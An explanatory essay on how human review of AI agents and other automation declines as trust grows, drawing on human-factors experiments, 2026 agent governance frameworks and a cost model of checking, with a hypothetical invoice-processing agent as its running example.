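# How people stop checking trusted automation, and what that does to its reliability record

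## How a record of reliability depends on who checks

When an organisation adopts a new automated system, people usually review its output, and they review less once they have found few mistakes for a while. Companies now do the same with AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. But review is the main way anyone learns about mistakes. If people review fewer tasks, or review them less carefully, the count of known errors falls whether or not the work improves, and the lower count looks like a reason to review even less. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about parts of this problem since at least the early 1980s, when the concern was automation in process plants and aircraft.

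In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company gives an AI agent 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, books it to an account and releases the payment. At first, clerks review every invoice. They find some errors early on and few after that. After a few good months, the finance manager, who has other work for the clerks, tells them to review only a fraction. By the end of the year, the log shows almost no errors. It would show the same number whether the agent got better, the invoices got easier, or the agent still makes as many errors as it did in the spring and most of them now go unseen.

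### What the log contains

A reliability record is the log of tasks done and errors found that people use to decide how much to trust a system in future. If an invoice has no error logged, a clerk may have checked it and found it correct, or nobody may have opened it. Readers can't distinguish these cases unless the log also shows who reviewed what.

To distinguish the agent's performance from its record, let N be the number of invoices it processes in a period and F the number of errors reviewers find in them.

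| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | p | Share of all invoices the agent gets wrong, whether or not anyone notices |
| Check rate | m | Share of invoices that a person or another system reviews |
| Detection probability | d | Chance that a review of a faulty invoice finds the fault |
| Recorded error rate | F / N | Errors found, divided by all invoices processed, checked or not |
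| Found-per-check rate | F / (mN) | Errors found, divided by invoices checked |

The company knows N and F, and it knows m if it keeps track of its reviews. What it wants to know is p, which it can't observe directly. The recorded error rate is easy to compute and easy to misread, because it falls when the agent makes fewer errors, when clerks open fewer invoices, and when clerks open as many as before but miss more. The found-per-check rate is a better guide after a cut in reviews, since the invoices nobody opened drop out of the denominator. It still falls when clerks start to skim, though, and it describes only the invoices they opened, which may not resemble the rest. (Errors that come to light without a review, say because a supplier complains, need a column of their own. Mixed into F, they would make the reviews look more productive than they were.)

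Detection probability is the hardest of these to monitor. A manager can set the check rate and confirm it from the log, but the log shows the same completed review whether a clerk reads a purchase order line by line or glances at the total and clicks "approve".

### How a record buys independence

Several frameworks published in 2026 turn the finance manager's rule of thumb into formal criteria. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) sorts agents into four levels. An "Intern" agent only observes and reports. A "Junior" agent recommends actions, and a human must approve each one. A "Senior" agent acts and then notifies people, and a "Principal" agent works on its own within its domain. A Junior agent becomes eligible for promotion after four weeks in which people accepted more than 95% of its recommendations, and a Senior agent after eight weeks without a critical incident.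 Promotion also requires security tests and sign-offs.

Both thresholds depend on who is checking. The acceptance rate measures what the approvers did, so a clerk who approves every invoice unread gives the agent a perfect score. Yet elsewhere the framework labels the same 95% as accuracy. The Alliance lists approval fatigue among the risks at the Junior level but doesn't say what this means for its own promotion test. Eight weeks without a critical incident is evidence of reliability only if someone would have noticed an incident, and at the Senior level the people concerned learn of the agent's actions from notifications afterward.

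*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time, based on its correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window of consecutive outputs that a human had to correct. The rate must be below a set ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. A human must also authorise the promotion, and where a validated automatic quality score exists, enough of the outputs must pass it. Because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, Weber and Taneja want organisations to monitor reviewers too, with periodic planted test cases. Their scheme also demotes an agent automatically when its correction rate climbs too high. This trigger has the fewest corrections to act on at the top tier, where humans step in only for exceptions, so detecting problems there depends mostly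 on automatic monitoring.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats much the same number as a possible warning. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking the human override rate, meaning how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Unusually short response times may be another. If clerks override 3% of the invoice agent's proposals, the agent meets the Alliance's threshold for promotion, but under IMDA's framework the same rate may mean the clerks are approving proposals without checking them properly. Either reading could be right, depending on how many faults the clerks would have caught if there had been more to catch, and the override rate alone doesn't measure that.

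Consistency is even weaker evidence of reliability than acceptance. According to *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), organisations can gradually reduce human intervention as agents show consistent and predictable behaviour. But an agent can be consistent and predictable while making the same mistake every time, such as booking every software licence to the wrong account.

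Cutting reviews can still be reasonable, because reviewing takes time and agents produce more to review. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 10,000 software developers in which the adoption of generative AI went along with 98% more merged code changes and a 91% rise in review time. IMDA regards continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale, and describes lighter arrangements, such as having a human approve only critical steps like payments above a predefined amount. The invoice company might well adopt that rule. It would protect the company against large single losses, but nobody would check small invoices, so their record would stay clean no matter what the agent did with them.

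People may also rely on reliability records that others compiled. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes certificates that a third-party body would issue to developers so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves. Someone who relies on such a certificate can't see the reviews behind it, so the issuing body would have to know how much checking was done and how thorough it was.

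### Errors that announce themselves and errors that don't

Some errors come to light without a review because they have visible effects, such as a crash or a complaint, but silent errors stay unknown unless someone looks for them. Maintenance engineers have long made a similar distinction for equipment. Reliabilityweb's *How would you describe the concept of hidden failure?* illustrates it with a boiler that normally runs below 180 psi and has a safety valve meant to open above 200. If the valve sticks shut, the boiler runs as it did before, and the crew has no reason to suspect the valve until the pressure rises and they need it.

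The invoice agent makes errors of both kinds. If it underpays a supplier, the supplier will probably complain. If it pays the same invoice twice, the supplier may not notice or may say nothing. An expense in the wrong tax category can sit in the books until an auditor finds it. Complaints therefore overrepresent the errors that give someone a reason to object. A month without complaints is decent evidence that the agent isn't underpaying suppliers, but very poor evidence that it isn't paying invoices twice.

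### Complacency and bias

Human-factors research has two terms for what can go wrong with reviewers. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, and missing failures as a result. A clerk who barely glances at the review queue as it runs through is complacent. Because the definition depends on actual reliability, a clerk who checks an excellent agent only now and then may be allocating time well. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. A clerk shows it by opening an invoice, reading the agent's note that it matches the purchase order, and approving it without opening the order. Complacency can lower both the check rate and the detection probability. Automation bias lowers the detection probability but leaves the check rate unchanged, so it doesn't show up in the log.

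Many writers use "automation bias" to cover everything. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and includes the drop in vigilance. The paper distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's incorrect directions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, makes the track record part of the definition, describing automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a system "that has performed reliably in the past". This definition does not address how anyone knows that the system performed reliably.

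### The loop

Put together, these pieces form a loop of four steps:

1. A good record raises people's trust in the system.
2. People who trust the system check less of its work, or check it less closely.
3. Less checking finds fewer errors.
4. With fewer errors found, the record improves, and trust rises again.

How much trust reduces checking depends on the people, their workload and how serious an error would be for them. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of the research, explains that trust guides how far people rely on automation when fully understanding the system is impractical. Few clerks, for example, could say how a language model reads an invoice. Reduced checking has the same effect on the record whether it results from trust or from a manager cutting reviews to save money.

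The agent's recorded error rate can fall while its true error rate stays the same. This can happen without anyone being careless by the office's standards, because those standards can slip too. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* relays an argument by Johann Rehberger, who applies to AI an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster. Organisations that relax a safety rule without bad consequences come to treat the relaxed rule as normal. Each month with fewer reviews and no reported problems makes a further cut in reviews seem less risky.

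Visible failures slow the loop. Suppose the agent pays a large invoice to the wrong supplier and the right one threatens to sue. The manager trusts the agent less and orders more reviews, which uncover silent errors that had been accumulating for months. This effect depends on how many of the agent's errors are visible and how soon they surface, so it is weakest for a system whose mistakes are nearly all silent.

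For a visible failure to count against a system, people must also recognise it as the system's failure. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system (not an AI system) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence of faults in the software, those who relied on it preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. They blamed the postmasters for the visible errors, so the software kept its reputation.

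### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gave an early statement of the monitoring problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for trouble. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator to make sure that the automation works. Drawing on studies of vigilance, she argued that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. An alarm can alert them to trouble, but she pointed out that someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks, and that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

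She also noted that a controller that keeps correcting for a developing problem can "camouflage" it until it is beyond control, and she concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In the terms used above, she wanted designers to turn silent errors into visible ones. This is harder with an invoice agent than with a pump, because the agent's wrong answers come in the same format as its right ones.

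Bainbridge worried mainly about operators who miss a failure or have lost the skill to deal with it, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a similar case about the people who now oversee AI. She said less about records, though she did remark, when discussing designers' mistakes, that some types of error may be reported more readily than others. Plants had tried to keep operators alert by making them log instrument readings, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another common suggestion was to raise the rate of signals artificially so that operators had more to detect. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operators would then stop trusting it.

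## Why people check trusted automation less and notice less

In 1983, Bainbridge predicted that operators would stop watching equipment that had long worked well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how many failures people miss when monitoring such equipment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Other researchers have reused their method many times, and much of what human-factors specialists believe about complacency is based on it.

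### The 1993 experiment

Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up of the main experiment, which had 24 adult participants. Each participant had three tasks in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of its window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring.

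Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. Usually the software caught this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. After ten seconds the simulation reset any pointer that nobody had caught, so a miss did no lasting harm.

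Some participants had software with constant reliability, which caught either 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%) in every ten-minute block. For the others, the software alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the constant and variable groups had equally reliable software and the same number of failures to find.

Participants whose software had constant reliability detected 33% of the failures, and those whose software had variable reliability detected 82%. The groups didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters shut the software off. The constant-reliability group then improved but didn't catch up with the variable-reliability group.

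In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not. They were evidently able to see a stray pointer. With two other tasks to do, and software that behaved the same way for an hour or two, they seem to have stopped looking for one. The instructions may have encouraged this. The experimenters told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, though they also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to back it up. (The psychologist Neville Moray has objected that missed failures don't by themselves prove that anyone checked too little.)

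A detection probability of 33% can cancel the benefit of automation. Participants caught about 75% of malfunctions when they did all three tasks by hand. If software catches 56% of malfunctions and a person catches a third of the rest, together they find about 71%, slightly less than an attentive person finds without software. If the software catches 87.5%, the same inattentive person raises the total to about 92%. Whether complacency makes the combination worse than manual work therefore depends on how good the automation is, and with good automation the total can look good even when the person contributes very little.

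Parasuraman and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the constant group did equally badly at both levels of reliability. They had expected consistency to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form an impression of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that impression if the device keeps behaving the same way. But the study divided 24 people among four reliability schedules, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the level of reliability, and later studies with much more reliable systems did find one.

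The basic result has held up in similar experiments. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes a 1997 follow-up in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether participants had neglected them because they were off to one side. People still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found more complacency when reliability was constantly high, using a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots who trained with the automation for either 30 or 60 minutes.

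### A single failure

In the 1993 study, even the better software missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, and the worse software missed one about every 86 seconds. Nobody would keep such an unreliable system in a real cockpit. If people monitor badly when failures come every few minutes, they would probably do worse when failures almost never come, but the 1993 data can't confirm this.

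Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, gave participants one automation failure to detect in a 30-minute session. Only about half of those who also had other flight tasks noticed it, and fewer noticed when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the wait for a failure over three sessions. Their participants flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the displays that took the most mental effort to read. This last result suggests a problem for people who review contracts or software, which take more effort to check than a pointer on a dial.

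Experiments of this kind are realistic, but each participant gets only one chance to detect the failure. Researchers can therefore measure what share of people caught it, but not any one person's probability of detecting it.

Some of the decline would happen even if people didn't trust the system. Psychologists call the loss of attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of occupational studies in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes in settings that included hospitals, nuclear plants and air traffic control. They suspect a biological limit that training and motivation can't remove, but they call this an open question and acknowledge that experienced operators sometimes compensate better at work than laboratory results suggest. The vigilance decrement can't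 fully explain the 1993 experiment, however, because people who only had to watch the gauges remained good at it, and the constant and variable groups spent the same amount of time at the screen.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, but one study also tested professionals. It put 8 experienced pilots and 12 non-pilots through the same simulation, and was one of several collected for the US Navy in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993). The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when they did the task by hand and about 55% of the failures once the software took over. Non-pilots in the earlier experiment had fallen from 75% to about 32%. The pilots' expertise seems to have reduced the effect without removing it, although eight pilots are too few to say by how much.

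Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, controllers were less likely to find it than when they worked without the aid. But an earlier air-traffic simulation by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), as Prinzel recounts, had a milder result. Participants used an aid that failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. They responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, which isn't what one would expect if two hours with the aid had made them complacent. Parasuraman and his co-authors put this down to the short session and to participants having only one task, and they designed the 1993 experiment accordingly.

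Pilots can also follow wrong advice when their own senses contradict it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. An aid that identified the type of icing improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. They did worse still when the aid was wrong and also recommended what to do.

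### Looking without seeing

Several experiments suggest that people's failure to look is only part of the problem, so an organisation that made sure reviewers opened every document would only partly solve it.

Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, placed the gauges on top of the tracking display, where participants had to look anyway. The participants still missed failures, so having the gauges in view evidently wasn't enough for them to notice every failure.

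In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey could trace more exactly what people had looked at. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and offered to arrange the repair. To check the diagnosis, the students had to click on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the experimenters had a log of every reading each student opened. The students had been told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and to always cross-check it.

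After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Most students noticed, but 11 of the 88 accepted it. Six of the 11 had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, so a reviewer relying on the log would have recorded their checks as complete.

The experimenters then stopped the program and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five couldn't report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, although they had just opened a display showing it was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted its diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

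Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The evidence comes from only five people and depends on their recall. A student might have noticed the low flow, explained it away and later misremembered it as normal. Manzey and colleagues report the same three routes to accepting wrong advice (incomplete checks, inattentive checks, and knowingly discounting the evidence), but they used the same simulation in the same laboratory, so this isn't independent confirmation. Still, the students who looked and didn't see had done everything a typical review procedure can verify. Requiring the invoice company's clerks to open both the invoice and the purchase order wouldn't by itself stop a clerk from approving totals that differ.

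### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers may also become less likely to notice an error because errors are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

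This happens even without a machine to trust, but it matters for automation because good automation makes errors rare. Reviewers who behaved like Wolfe's volunteers would find 84 of 100 errors if an agent got 10% of 1,000 items wrong. If the agent improved until it got only 1% wrong, they would find 7 of 10. The agent would be making a tenth as many errors, but reviewers would be finding a twelfth as many, so the improvement would look modestly larger than it was. Nobody can therefore measure detection probability while errors are common and assume that it stays the same as they become rare.

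Other researchers soon asked whether the volunteers had just been pressing keys too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, used images more like those from baggage scanners, and people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Hasty responses seem to explain the effect better in easy searches, where people realise at once that they have made a mistake, than in hard ones.

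The evidence from medicine is mixed too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory session in which half the cases were positive. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. The results can be reconciled because Gur's measure of accuracy captures how well readers can tell abnormal images from normal ones. A reader who demands stronger evidence before reporting anything can tell them apart as well as before while raising fewer false alarms and missing more disease, and the misses are what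 matter for a record of errors found.

The rarity effect also fits poorly with the 1993 experiment, in which people with two failures per block did no worse than people with seven. But the groups were small, and both failure rates were high for real automation. Bailey and Scerbo studied more reliable systems and found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose, as the visual-search results would predict.

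### Loss of skill

Paying attention does little for reviewers who no longer know what a fault looks like. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills they seldom use, but short experiments provide little evidence about this. In one of the studies by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual work performed no worse when they took a task back. In the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues compared aids that only diagnosed a fault, aids that also recommended actions, and aids that carried out the whole repair once the operator agreed. People had trouble returning to manual work only after using the last kind. If that result generalises, reviewers who still do part of the job themselves should keep their skills longer than reviewers who only approve.

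The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the system to 22.4% in the three months after. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, these experienced doctors lost it quickly.

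The fall in doctors' detection rate without AI, after their centres had introduced it, may not reflect a loss of skill. The researchers compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centres introduced AI, so fatigue or haste could explain the result. Doctors also found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. Loss of skill can't easily explain that second fall, unless doctors had come to search less carefully with AI as well. Different patients or a heavier workload would explain both falls.

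Even if AI did cause the decline, the study can't show whether the doctors had become less able to recognise adenomas or had got used to waiting for the system to point them out. The remedy would differ, because lost skill takes practice to rebuild, while a habit of waiting might fade once doctors know the system is off. In either case, the doctors would miss more adenomas when they worked without it.

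### Learned carelessness and the effect of failures

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines findings on complacency and automation bias in one model. The model starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to rely on a particular system without checking it. This tendency depends on features of the system, such as how reliable and consistent it is and how much it does, and on the person's attitudes and self-confidence. It doesn't always affect behaviour. A person with one task and plenty of time may monitor a trusted system well, as the single-task participants did in 1993. With several tasks competing for attention, the same person looks at the automation less often, or looks and takes in less. This has no visible effect until the automation fails and the person either misses the failure or acts on the wrong advice.

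The results of skipping checks affect the tendency to skip them through two feedback loops. In the positive loop, someone skips a check, saves effort, and nothing goes wrong. Since the automation is usually right, this happens repeatedly, and the person skips more checks. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, the automation fails, the person suffers or at least notices the consequences, and they go back to checking.

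Both loops depend on what the person experiences, which may differ greatly from what the system does. A clerk who approves a duplicate payment and never hears about it has saved the same effort as one who approves a correct payment, and neither sees anything go wrong. Unnoticed errors therefore strengthen the positive loop just as correct work does. The 1993 participants who missed two-thirds of the failures were using software that was, from what they could see, much more reliable than it really was.

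Reichenbach and colleagues tested both loops and found much stronger evidence for the negative one. Half of their students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the very start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted its advice, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The students who saw the early failure also opened more of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses (97.4%, against 92.0% for the others), and they kept this up for the whole session. Every student had received the warning, but experiencing a failure had more effect. Bahner and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit from exposing people to failures during training.

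The positive loop predicts that people check less as correct diagnoses accumulate, but the students in Reichenbach's experiment did not check significantly less. A longer run of correct diagnoses also didn't make them more likely to accept a wrong one. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. These numbers are no evidence that long experience hurts, though they are too small to show that it helps. The experiment may have been poorly suited to detecting learned carelessness, since the students had just spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had instructions to check every time. Bailey and Scerbo did find that monitoring declined with experience, over more sessions and with other tasks competing for attention. Together, the two results suggest that the positive loop is real but needs time,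 or a heavy workload, to develop.

It is unclear whether trust itself makes people check automation less. In the experiments in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less well. But greater reliability both raised trust and worsened monitoring, so trust may not have caused the poorer monitoring. In the life-support experiment, the students' trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed almost perfect throughout. Questionnaires that measure a person's general inclination to complacency were only modestly related to actual monitoring in the work that Prinzel reviews. A company that surveys its clerks about how much they trust the invoice agent will therefore learn little about how carefully they review it.

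If the model is right, people should also handle the first failure of a reliable system worst. Thackray and Touchstone's participants were slower the first time, and Reichenbach's students made more mistakes on a first failure than on a second, though most still caught the first one. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, about half of the participants missed the only failure they faced. People seem to handle a first failure better or worse depending on how busy they are and how hard the failure is to see, and no single figure from these experiments would apply to an office or a control room.

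Researchers know more about when complacency arises than about the mental process behind it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, an earlier attempt to model the process computationally, starts from the complaint that the subject had good empirical knowledge but lacked a strong theory. Parasuraman and Manzey's framework organises results but doesn't predict after how many uneventful days a given reviewer will start to skim.

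### What restored attention

Two changes brought detection back up in the laboratory. One was to vary the software's reliability, which kept detection at 82% in a 1993 experiment. In practice, this would mean making a good system worse for part of the time, which would cause real errors as well as the loss of trust that Bainbridge predicted.

The other approach was to hand the task back to people for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants work with the flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes without the software. In a second group, only members whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. A control group kept the software on throughout.

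An early account of this work, in Morrison's collection, gives figures for 18 non-pilots in three groups. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected about 35% of the software's failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the software resumed the task, and the two groups that had taken over the gauges then detected about 62% on average. In the first block after the switch back, they caught roughly twice as many failures as the control group. It made little difference whether everyone took over the task or only those who had been monitoring badly. Experienced pilots also benefited.

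The improvement faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, participants took over the gauges again half an hour later, and their detection stayed higher for the rest of the session. The researchers concluded that an organisation could choose the level of detection it wanted and schedule manual periods often enough to maintain it. This conclusion goes further than their data, which cover a couple of hours of work by small groups. Very frequent switching may also harm performance. In a preliminary analysis of a different experiment, in which people or the computer could turn automatic tracking on and off, performance got worse as the number of switches rose.

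It isn't clear why the manual periods worked. They may have renewed people's involvement in the task or reminded them how to do it. They also gave people many more malfunctions to find, since the software was no longer catching most of them first. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, made people better at finding rare targets afterwards. If frequent malfunctions are what helped in the flight simulation, a manual period in which nothing goes wrong would help less. If the invoice company had its clerks process a batch by hand every month, but the batch contained no difficult invoices, the clerks might go back to reviewing the agent's work no more alert than before.

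## When checking less is the sensible choice

Researchers who count missed failures usually take a high count as a sign of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. Aerossurance's aviation safety article *Complacency* quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several jobs can't look at everything at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. In a simulation like the one from 1993, where a stray pointer resets after ten seconds, someone who can glance at the gauges only once every 20 seconds will catch at most about half of the failures.

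Moray developed the argument in 2003. He said that to find out whether people are complacent, researchers have to compare how often people check with the optimal rate, which depends on the system's reliability, the effort of checking and the consequences of missing a failure. People who check less than this are complacent, and people who check more are sceptical. A very reliable system needs few checks, so even people who check at the optimal rate will often miss its rare failures. Nobody worked out whether the constant-reliability or the variable-reliability group in the 1993 experiment came closer to that rate.

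### Measuring checks instead of misses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered the objection in 2008 with an experiment that measured checking directly instead of counting misses. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and the experimenters logged which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. They compared these with a normative standard, the set of readings needed to verify the diagnosis fully, and found that people opened too few. Those who checked least were also more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, although checking too little didn't always lead to that mistake. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who hadn't.

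The experiment showed that people gathered less evidence than a full verification takes. It's weaker evidence that they gathered less than they should have by Moray's test, because expecting full verification every time ignores the time and effort a check takes and how rarely the aid is wrong. If one diagnosis in a thousand were wrong and every reading took time from another urgent task, it would be sensible to skip some. The training result is stronger evidence that some people checked the wrong amount. Checking took the same time and effort in both groups, and both had the same aid, so the same amount of checking was best for both. At least one group must have checked too much or too little, though it could have been the group that checked more.

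A sensible person might also check more after seeing a failure because they now think failures are more common. The results in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* fit this explanation. Some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms in training, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarm afterward, but they verified the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did. People seem to learn about the function they have seen fail. If so, an invoice clerk who has found a duplicate payment will look harder for duplicates but not for wrong tax codes.

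### What a check is worth

Moray's test needs a figure for the best amount of checking, and a simple rule supplies one when a company can put a price on checks and errors. Let c be the cost of checking one task and L the loss from a fault that gets through. Without a check, the expected loss on a task is p × L, where p is the true error rate. With a check, the company pays c and still loses L if the task is faulty and the reviewer misses the fault, which happens with probability p × (1 − d), where d is the detection probability. Checking is cheaper if

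c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, or equivalently, p × d × L > c.

Suppose it costs $2 to check an invoice, a missed error costs $500, and clerks find 80% of the errors in the invoices they check. Checking saves money only if the error rate is above 0.5%, since 2 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.005. If the agent gets 0.4% of its 10,000 monthly invoices wrong, checking them all costs $20,000 and prevents 32 of the 40 errors, which saves $16,000. The company loses less money if it checks none of the invoices and accepts all 40 errors. Its clerks would then miss every error without being complacent by Moray's test.

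The same rule can justify skimming. If a quick glance costs 50 cents and finds 30% of faults, glancing is the best choice for error rates between about 0.33% and 0.6%. Below that range, it's cheaper not to look, and above it, a careful check is worth the extra money. So a manager who sees clerks approve invoices after a few seconds can't conclude from that alone that they are shirking. The rule also supports checking large payments but not small ones. At an error rate of 0.4%, a $2 check pays for itself on any invoice where an error would cost more than $625.

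### When nothing can correct the estimate

The rule requires the true error rate, but the manager has only an estimate. While the estimate is above 0.5%, clerks check invoices, and their findings correct it if it is too high. Once it falls below 0.5%, they stop checking, and the manager learns nothing more about silent errors. If the estimate is then too low, no checks will correct it, so the mistaken estimates that last are those that make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

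A manager can fall into this trap quickly without any mistake in reasoning. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the agent gets 0.1% or 1.5% of invoices wrong. The average is 0.8%, so the clerks start checking, and the manager updates the odds after each result using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each check that finds nothing makes the lower error rate a little more likely. After 82 consecutive checks that find nothing, the expected error rate drops below 0.5% and the clerks stop. But if the agent actually gets 1.5% wrong, there is still a 37% chance that the first 82 checks find nothing. The company would then bear the cost of about 150 errors a month, even though full checking would cost $20,000 a month and prevent $60,000 of losses.

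The rule misled the manager because it includes only what a check saves on the invoice being checked. It leaves out the check's value as evidence about future invoices. That value is large in this example because, when the clerks stopped checking, the manager still saw a 28% chance that the agent had the higher error rate. Checking 100 randomly chosen invoices a month would cost $200, and over a year it would turn up about 14 errors if the agent was bad and about one if it was good. That is little to spend to find out whether the company is losing a net $40,000 a month by not checking.

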